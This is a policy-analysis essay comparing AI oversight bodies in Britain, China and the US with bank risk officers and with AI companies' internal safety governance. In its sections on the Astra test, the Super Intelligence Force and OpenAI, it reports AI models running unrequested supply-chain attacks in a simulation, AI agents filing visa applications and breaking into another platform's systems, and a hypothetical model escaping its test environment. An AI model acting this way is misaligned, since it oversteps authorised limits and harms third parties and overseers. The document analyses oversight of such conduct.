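The institute's best route to Burnham at first was Jade Leung, who was both his adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. Jerome Jaffe had depended on Egil Krogh for access to Nixon in much the same way. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". The new adviser need not come from the institute, and the July announcement gave the head of the institute no stated right to see the prime minister.

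The institute still reached Burnham that autumn, writing him a four-page letter on 29 November that is available on the government's website (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute warned that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. It also told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

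Burnham quoted the institute's conclusions to a committee of MPs the next day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to make AI safety the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Burnham had other reasons for his new interest besides the letter. A cyber-attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he believed the attackers had used AI. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought AI had been a side issue for him in July, and one credited both the attack and the letter with changing his mind. If they are right, four months in the prime minister's own part of the government had not been enough to get his full attention.

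Burnham's attention is still valuable. The institute already had, by one estimate, about eight times the budget of its American counterpart (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defences (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). But Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help without requiring them to do anything.

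### What happened after the Astra test

The institute can do little about a worrying result, as its test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows. Before OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September 2026, the institute gave it a hacking exercise in a simulated network and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber requests.

Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 per cent of the runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches a victim through software the victim relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had done the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

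The institute calls this sort of behaviour cheating, and its research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Still, the test does not show that customers could get the same result, because the public version of Astra has the filters and refuses advanced cyber requests. It is better evidence of what Astra might do if the filters failed or if OpenAI's staff ran it without them.

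The institute could discuss the result with OpenAI, tell ministers and publish it. The findings came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. If the institute had asked OpenAI to wait, OpenAI could lawfully have refused. Ministers could also have asked, or told government departments not to use Astra, but no British law let them hold back the release until the institute was satisfied.

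A company can also decline to be tested. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that a government spokesperson, asked about this, said the institute was still working with Anthropic and had just tested Astra. By October the institute again had access to major American models before their release. The interruption may have been harmless, but nobody in Britain had the authority to end it.

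That October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they couldn't control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. The government's cyber security bill would require operators of essential services, the likely victims of serious attacks, to report them within 24 hours.

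In September 2026, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a stronger bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban AI systems able to neutralise or get round human authorities. It is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law without the government's support.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that a regulator would learn less, because a company that fears a ban has a reason to hide its problems, whereas it may show them to a partner that can only help fix them. The argument has some force, since much of what the institute knows comes from cooperation. It explains why the institute might not want to issue bans itself, but not why no other part of the government can issue one after reading the institute's results.

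### One Chinese office with two names

The Cyberspace Administration of China has powers that the British institute lacks because of its unusual position in both the Communist Party and the state. As a state agency, it writes regulations and fines companies. Under a different name, the same staff serve as the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. Official documents describe the two offices as one institution with two names and list it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee.

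The Party side gives the office its rank. Chinese ministries belong to the State Council, the cabinet that the premier leads, and one ministry cannot normally give orders to another of equal rank. Before 2014, several ministries and agencies shared and competed for control of the internet. When Xi set up the Party body that became the commission, the premier joined it as one of Xi's deputies. The commission could therefore settle disputes between ministries, and its office could remind a reluctant minister that the decision came from a body led by Xi.

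The Cyberspace Administration gets its legal powers from the state side. In 2014 the State Council authorised it to manage internet content across the country. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, also made it responsible for coordinating cybersecurity work, while the police and the industry ministry kept their own duties.

The Cyberspace Administration runs a large system of censorship and data regulation, so unlike Byrnes, who had no programme of his own, it has its own policies to defend when it coordinates ministries. Outsiders do not know how often its director sees Xi.

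### The Didi case

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterwards that the Cyberspace Administration had suggested that Didi delay the sale. Chinese officials worried that a foreign listing could expose sensitive data, such as where Didi's passengers travelled.

Two days later, the Cyberspace Administration announced a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By mid-July its officials had entered the company's offices with staff from six other bodies, including the police, the state security ministry and Didi's usual regulator, the transport ministry.

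This is clearer evidence of power over a company than over other departments, because no ministry is known to have objected. But the Cyberspace Administration took charge of a company mainly in another ministry's field and led an investigation that the security services joined. Britain's institute could not have gone beyond the first suggestion.

The Cyberspace Administration acted before part of the legal basis was in place. The review rules then in force covered purchases by operators of critical infrastructure and did not mention foreign listings. On 10 July, more than a week after it acted, the agency proposed an amendment. The final version requires a company that holds the personal data of more than a million users to pass a review before it lists abroad.

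In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and two of its executives a million yuan each. The agency listed 16 kinds of violation, such as collecting passengers' facial recognition data unlawfully. It also claimed that Didi had endangered national security, but kept the details secret. Didi had left the New York exchange the month before, and it could not register new users again until January 2023.

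The speed of the intervention would be useful in an emergency. If an AI company were about to release a model that could attack hospitals, an office with these powers could stop the release the same day. But that speed also let the office punish a company severely before anyone outside the office could check whether the danger was real.

### How the 2023 AI rules became milder

The Cyberspace Administration does not win every argument. In April 2023 it published strict draft rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. The final version, which appeared in July, was considerably milder:

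- The draft covered research and development. The final rules exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public in China.
- The draft made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate and objective. The final rules ask them to take effective measures to improve it.
- The draft gave a provider three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final rules have no such deadline.

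The Cyberspace Administration had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final rules with it. Three of them, the planning commission and the science and industry ministries, promote technology and growth. The final rules include new passages encouraging innovation, as those three would have wanted. However, the negotiations were private, and Chinese companies and academics had also criticised the draft, so the signatures do not prove who obtained which change.

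Later in April 2023 the Politburo, which Xi leads, called for more attention both to developing general AI and to preventing its risks. The Cyberspace Administration's direct connection to Xi was probably less useful once he wanted AI companies to grow.

The Cyberspace Administration kept the power that mattered most to it, which in practice is to approve China's public chatbots. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must still pass a security assessment and register its algorithms.

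It has since extended its control to chatbots that imitate people. Its draft rules of December 2025 on human-like AI services would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. Rules on such services took effect in July 2026.

### Controlling content and testing for danger

Most of this supervision concerns the content AI services produce for users. Under a Chinese technical standard from February 2024, providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought not to answer. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of personal rights.

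Some of these tests protect users as well as the Party. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a bomb is safer by any country's standards. But a model could pass them all and still behave as Astra did in the British simulation, because the tests check how a model answers questions and the danger there lay in what Astra did to other computers. The rules on human-like AI address a real psychological danger, but they too concern the conversation between a service and its user.

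The British institute has roughly the opposite combination. It tests whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack or help make a biological weapon, and no longer covers bias or free speech. It cannot block a model that does badly in these tests.

Some Chinese laboratories and state institutes study the more extreme dangers, but somebody would have to persuade the Cyberspace Administration to act on their findings. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found relatively little government involvement in the Chinese AI Safety Network, which LabourList's contributor later cited as one of the bodies modelled on Britain's institute. They could not tell whether the members' projects had anything to do with the network.

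### Party status and legal accountability

Jamie Horsley, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued in 2022 that the Cyberspace Administration is hard to hold to account because it is both a state agency and a Party body. Chinese law lets people and companies sue a state agency over a fine or an order, and it requires state agencies to publish certain information. Neither rule applies to Party bodies. A company may not know whether a decision came from the agency or the Party commission, and so whether it can challenge the decision.

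The Cyberspace Administration issues its fines and regulations under its state name, and in 2023 it published enforcement procedures that let a company ask for a hearing before a large fine. These formal safeguards are less useful if the commission has already made the important decision, because neither the officials holding the hearing nor a Chinese court is likely to overrule a body that Xi chairs.

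Didi publicly accepted the penalty and thanked the authorities for their guidance, so no court tested the safeguards by examining whether the Cyberspace Administration had stayed within its powers.

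## White House AI leadership, 2024–2026

Donald Trump has named two White House AI czars since he won the 2024 election. The first, the investor David Sacks, advised him until early 2026. The second, Jay Clayton, has led the Super Intelligence Force since October 2026 and is also the director of national intelligence. Both men had access to Trump, but neither received authority to order departments or companies to act on AI. In May 2026, after Sacks had left the role, Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on new AI models, reportedly after a phone call from Sacks.

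### David Sacks as AI and crypto adviser

Trump announced in December 2024 that Sacks would advise the administration on policy as his AI and crypto czar, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. The post did not need Senate confirmation. Sacks would count as a czar under Pfiffner's definition but not under Sollenberger and Rozell's, because he had no final say over policy.

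Trump's first AI order, in January 2025, gave Sacks a limited formal role. He and two other advisers had to write an action plan and pick out any steps taken under Joe Biden's AI order that conflicted with the new policy. The agency heads then had to suspend or withdraw those steps themselves. The White House (2025) also listed the holder of his post as a member of its AI education task force, alongside the president's domestic policy adviser and the first lady's chief of staff.

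Sacks worked for the government part-time and kept his position at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances but allows waivers, and the White House gave him some. Critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that he was shaping policy for an industry in which he still had a stake. His defenders pointed to the investments he had sold and argued that the government needed advice from people who knew the business.

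A waiver makes an adviser's participation lawful, but he may still gain or lose from the decision. Even so, Sacks's opinions do not prove he was protecting his investments. Someone who thinks AI companies will do best under light regulation is likely both to invest in them and to argue against regulating them.

Sacks stepped down in early 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of mostly outside experts. He no longer ran AI policy, even in name, but he could still reach Trump by phone.

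### The order Trump postponed on 21 May

By May 2026, officials had drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that most of the leaked draft concerned the government's own defences. The federal cybersecurity agency would issue binding instructions to civilian agencies, and the personnel office would hire more security specialists. The Treasury would run a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the Treasury was given this job because its secretary, Scott Bessent, had played a large part in AI policy since Anthropic's Mythos model appeared.

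The disputed part invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough to qualify. Developers could refuse to take part, and the draft stated that it did not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

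One official said that Sacks had called Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly relayed industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American companies and let China catch up.

This account comes from an unnamed official, not from Sacks or Trump, and officials who lost the argument would have a reason to blame a secret call. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention several last-minute calls but name only Sacks as a caller. Another source gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and saw the order as something "doomers" wanted. Trump's stated reason is close to Sacks's reported argument, but Trump had been talking about the race with China for some time and may have needed little persuading. Still, his staff had invited the executives only the day before, so something probably changed his mind at the last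 moment.

The objections to the draft were reasonable. A company that waited 90 days for a review would release its model later than a competitor that did not. Officials who helped choose which businesses saw a model early could favour some over others, and a classified test would make this hard to check. Voluntary schemes sometimes become compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted all these drawbacks but thought the danger of AI-assisted hacking justified them. They are not neutral, since Frazier had earlier proposed a similar trial period.

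They also argued that cancelling the order would not keep the government out of the companies' affairs. The Commerce Department had already signed agreements with AI companies to test their models before release. Without a settled procedure, officials would go on negotiating access case by case, and after a serious attack the White House might write much harsher rules in a hurry.

The drafters also had access to Trump. Bessent, a cabinet secretary, reportedly wanted him to sign. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory. If the official's account is right, Sacks got his way that morning because he spoke to Trump when nobody was there to argue against him.

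In 1943 Roosevelt let Byrnes respond to the Navy's complaints about Byrnes. If Trump had likewise sent Sacks's objections to the drafters, they could have pointed to the clause that ruled out licensing, or offered a shorter review. Trump might still have cancelled the ceremony, but he would have heard both sides first. An AI office therefore needs to know how the president will handle complaints about it, because its own access is much less useful if an opponent can get a decision reversed in private.

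### The order Trump signed on 2 June

Trump signed the order twelve days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main reported change was a shorter early access period, 30 days instead of the 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

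The signed text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, based on how good the model is at cyber operations.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
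3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include a bank or an electricity company that wants to find its own weaknesses before criminals do.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer if the partners also need time with it. A developer can skip the process. Even if it takes part and the NSA finds that the model can break into hospitals' computers, the order gives nobody the authority to delay the release.

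The shorter period also makes the reviews easier to staff. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models to examine at once with 90-day reviews, and about two with 30-day reviews. Some officials may therefore have wanted a shorter period for practical reasons, and the timing alone does not prove that Sacks obtained it.

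Bessent's side got its order, with the voluntary scheme still in it, and the opponents got a review only a third as long. The clause against compulsory licensing also survived, but it was a small concession, because a president would generally need a statute to stop a company from releasing a model.

The order also gives the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security shared responsibility for the scheme. They must consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, but no single official is responsible for the whole scheme.

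### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October, five days after six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. (He prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has told the executive branch to use it.) In the post, which RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reproduces in full, he assigned the force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. He named four leaders, who would report to him and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, but he did not mention a budget or any power to give orders.

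The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out. All four leaders already have demanding jobs:

| Leader | Main job | Task on the force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs the force and helps lead work on the accord |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |
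| Emil Michael | Pentagon under secretary for research and engineering | Incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Critical infrastructure |

The Wall Street Journal described the force's charter before the first meeting. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles among the members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside. The officials quoted in the report expected companies to remain the main managers of AI risks. The force is to recommend ways to improve the government's response under existing powers.

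The force can therefore draw on its members' powers but has none of its own. For instance, Ferguson can ask his commission to investigate a company, and Hegseth can decide what the Pentagon buys. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Trump can dismiss Ferguson if he refuses to cooperate. But if Hegseth and Bessent disagree, Clayton, unlike Byrnes, cannot settle the matter with a directive.

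Clayton's other job, as intelligence director, gives him information on what foreign governments are doing with AI and a reason to see Trump regularly. He also has experience as a regulator and prosecutor from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission and later serving as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. But an intelligence director has many other emergencies to handle. Intelligence officials are also used to working in secret, which may not suit an office that has to explain its decisions to consumers and churches.

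Wiles has unusual influence over the force. She is a member, one of the two people it reports to, and, as chief of staff, Trump's usual gatekeeper. According to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, she will also decide whether to extend the force or hand its work to another agency. Her support could spare Clayton many arguments, but without it he will have to rely on whatever access he has as intelligence director.

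The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started the 120 days it has to report to Trump (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is therefore due about 12 February 2027, rather than 1 February, which would be 120 days after the announcement.

### Leading in AI and protecting the public

Trump wrote in his post that the force should keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Clayton thinks staying ahead helps protect those interests. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because adversaries with better AI would be more dangerous and the leading country would be better able to handle the risks.

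This is plausible for some dangers. If an American company builds a model that can find software flaws before a hostile government has a similar model, American hospitals and banks can use it to repair their systems first. The argument is less convincing when the danger comes from the leading model itself. Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes breaks out of its test environment, and a Chinese company is expected to release a similar model the following week. The force would have to choose between recommending a delay and protecting the American lead.

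The force has a milder form of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promotion and regulation, because it cannot issue licenses. But it will advise Trump on whether anyone should have that power. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's findings must cover both standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

### Sacks's study and the visa applications

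At its first meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report from the science and technology council on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Clayton said Sacks would lead the risk study. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

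Sacks has the technical contacts for the job, and he is not simply dismissive of AI risks. National Public Radio reported that he had backed the idea of a slowdown and recent warnings by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He seems to prefer restraint by companies to review by the government, which is consistent with his opposition to the draft order in May. In his study, he may examine the dangers thoroughly and still be sceptical of giving a government office more power.

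The force's first case involved AI agents that Anthropic was testing. Between May and August, the agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to a New York Times report summarised by MeriTalk (2026). Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent it from happening again.

Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force's leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate late notification, poor repairs or a refusal to take responsibility. Clayton repeated the message on 17 October, when he said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". He said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

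It is less clear what the government would do to a company that ignored him. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law generally applies to intentional access to a computer, so it may not cover a developer whose agent gets out of a test against the developer's wishes. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it would have to show that a particular failure was one.

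Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory incident reporting, and the charter raises the same question. Michael's committee is working on how companies should warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A voluntary system could begin quickly, and companies would have one place to call instead of guessing whether to contact the Pentagon, the FTC or the State Department.

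Voluntary reporting puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that reports ten incidents looks more dangerous than a competitor that had twenty and reported none. A legal duty to report, with penalties, would reduce this problem, but it would probably need an act of Congress. Some states already require companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so Congress could draw on their experience.

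### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, created by a 13 October memorandum. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) names Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss as the task force's leaders. Attorney General Todd Blanche said it would help the department work with Clayton.

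The task force is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps prosecutors' work from conflicting, recommends priorities and advises on legislation. It will also write guidance on prosecuting AI-related offences and on judging companies' efforts to comply with the law, according to the National Law Review (2026). The memorandum emphasises misuse of AI by foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters. This makes the task force better suited to finding people who use AI to commit crimes than to stopping a company from releasing a dangerous model.

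Prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, before they open an investigation, bring charges or settle a case that involves AI. The memorandum does not expressly require them to wait for the task force's approval, so this falls short of clearance power. Lawyers who analysed the memorandum for the National Law Review still expect the notices to slow investigations.

The notices could also help companies that have something to hide. Lawyers for a company under investigation by a California prosecutor can now also complain to an office in Washington. This may be useful if two prosecutors are pursuing the same incident under different theories. But if the task force sides with the company, the prosecutor could find it hard to continue, even without a formal veto.

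### Dates for the companies

The force's most concrete result so far came on 3 December, when officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to have internal safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027, they promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee at each company review compliance.

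These deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promise. Most fall before the force has to report, so Clayton can include the results. But hiring an auditor by December does not show that the auditor can see the relevant tests. The commitments are also voluntary, and if a company misses a deadline, the force can criticise it or ask Trump to intervene.

### Whether coordination is enough

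Supporters can point to the state of federal AI policy before October. The June order had divided one voluntary scheme among three departments, and in May the White House had no reliable way to settle a disagreement about it. The force brings Bessent and Sacks, who were reportedly on opposite sides, into the same discussions. This reduces the need for a surprise phone call, though one could still happen. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* called the force's remit "a fine starting place" for a government that had until recently paid too little attention.

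A temporary task force was also quick to set up, whereas a statute giving it power over companies might have taken many months. If the task force finds that agencies lack powers they need, it can recommend legislation with more evidence than Congress would have had in October.

Critics doubt that Trump wants such legislation, and he has rejected calls for more regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Trump or the next president could end the force without asking Congress.

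The force is legally weak, as its critics say, but it could still be effective if Trump backs Clayton as Nixon backed Jaffe. Nixon's support got Jaffe his heroin tests before he had a statute, and the companies want Trump's goodwill. No company is known to have openly refused to cooperate in the force's first two months, so it is unclear whether Trump would support Clayton if a large one did.

In November 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Many of them have promised to investigate AI companies and their links to the White House. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation of AI developers and stronger internal risk management. To give an AI office power over companies, Democrats would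 need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate.

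## Risk and safety officers inside banks and AI companies

Neither the British nor the American government can generally stop a company from releasing an AI model, so the decision usually belongs to people inside the company. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer. A large bank has a chief risk officer, who monitors how much the bank could lose, and economists have compared banks that place this officer differently in their hierarchies. AI companies are too few, and their safety committees too new, for that kind of comparison.

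### The chief risk officer's job

A bank makes money by taking risks, and the people who take them are usually paid well when they succeed. They also see only their own part of the bank. The mortgage department, the trading desk and the team that lends to builders may each have a modest stake in the housing market. Someone has to notice that a fall in house prices would hit all three at once.

In the United States, a bank's chief risk officer oversees the limits on how much risk the whole firm may take, makes sure that departments follow its risk policies, and tests the controls, according to Chambers' legal guide *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025). The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires the officer to report weaknesses and new risks to the board's risk committee.

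For banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, the regulations require the chief risk officer to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The chief executive can act on a warning the same day. The officer can also take it to the committee without waiting for the chief executive to refuse. The committee's members belong to the board, which can dismiss a chief executive who ignores the warning.

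The officer's pay must also be consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. A risk officer whose bonus grew with trading profits would have the same reason as the traders to overlook a danger. The regulations rely on the officer's access to the bank's top leadership and do not give the officer a veto over loans or trades, though a bank may grant one.

### Banks in the crisis of 2007–2008

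Kirschenmann (2011) pointed out in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* that academics had largely neglected the position of risk officers before the financial crisis. She was discussing an early version of the best-known study of the subject.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) measured the performance of up to 372 US banks in 2007 and 2008. It used buy-and-hold return, which is what a shareholder earned by buying shares at the start of the period and keeping them to the end, and return on equity, which is a bank's profit as a percentage of its shareholders' capital. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive, though in those years doing better often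 meant losing less.

The study compared reporting to the board with reporting to the chief executive, so it does not show whether reporting to both, as the regulations require, works equally well. It also measured results for shareholders, and an officer who protects them well may still accept too much risk for everyone else. A bank's failure can cost depositors and taxpayers far more than its shareholders invested, and an accident with an AI model could similarly do most of its damage outside the company.

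In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large US banking groups. A bank scored higher if, for example, its risk officer was a senior executive, earned a large salary compared with the chief executive's, and worked with an experienced and active risk committee. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

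### Why careful banks confuse the comparison

A well-run bank might both appoint a strong risk officer and lose less money, even if the officer made no difference. Suppose there are 100 careful banks, which lose 10 per cent of their value in a crisis, and 100 careless ones, which lose 40 per cent. The risk officer reports to the board at 80 of the careful banks and 20 of the careless ones. The average losses are then:

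- with an officer who reports to the board: (80 × 10 + 20 × 40) ÷ 100 = 16 per cent;
- without one: (20 × 10 + 80 × 40) ÷ 100 = 34 per cent.

The officers caused none of the 18-percentage-point gap. The bias can also make strong officers look worse than they are, because a bank moving into a dangerous business may hire a stronger officer if it expects trouble.

Ellul and Yerramilli reduced the problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years. This controls for lasting differences between banks, such as a long tradition of caution, but not for changes that happen together. For example, a new chief executive who dislikes risk may promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest investments in the same year.

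A law that forces banks to change is a better test, because careless banks have to comply too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that did not, and found no effect on risk from either the committee or the officer.

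This is a serious objection to reading the earlier studies as proof that the reporting line works, but it does not settle the matter. The years after the act were calm compared with 2008, which makes it hard to tell whether a risk officer would have prevented a disaster. A bank that creates the post only because the law requires it may also give the officer little influence. The studies suggest that banks that handle risk well often have a strong risk officer, but that appointing one will not by itself make a careless bank careful.

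JPMorgan Chase had a risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012, when it lost $6 billion on trades made by its chief investment office in London. According to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*, that office had its own risk officer and risk management. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told the Senate that the London office had misinformed senior management. He had an interest in giving that explanation, but it points to a real weakness. The chief risk officer could speak to anyone at the top but had nothing useful to tell them, because the information came from the people taking the risk. NASA's safety staff had the same problem during *Columbia*'s last flight.

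### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs before release. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

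The advisory group therefore has access but no power to override decisions, while the board committee has some. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent and have authority to delay a launch (Peters, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee then, and its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. Company leaders were to brief members on the safety tests for major releases, so the committee depends on the people it supervises for much of what it knows, as JPMorgan's management depended on London.

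A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable, but it has to write down its reasons, including when they would no longer hold. OpenAI also publishes test results when it launches a model, and must publish and justify major changes to the framework within 30 days.

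In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The same month, it dissolved the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The OECD page is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so the details may be unreliable. Moving safety work into the groups that build the models can bring it closer to the decisions, but it leaves fewer people working only on safety.

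OpenAI has also added checks that work more like clearance power. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) that can block a model even from internal use. By November, a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). According to the post, the advisory group "may" review the decisions and the board committee may oversee them. This leaves unclear which decisions must go to the committee.

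### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Among AI companies, Anthropic has had the role closest to a bank's chief risk officer. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The officer also received any staff reports that the company was breaking the policy. Jared Kaplan held the post that year while serving as the company's chief science officer, so the person checking the models was also responsible for much of the research behind them.

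The policy originally committed Anthropic to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. This worry about a race is reasonable, but the change weakens the risk officer. Without a written commitment, she has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is justified, not just show that the company has reached the limit.

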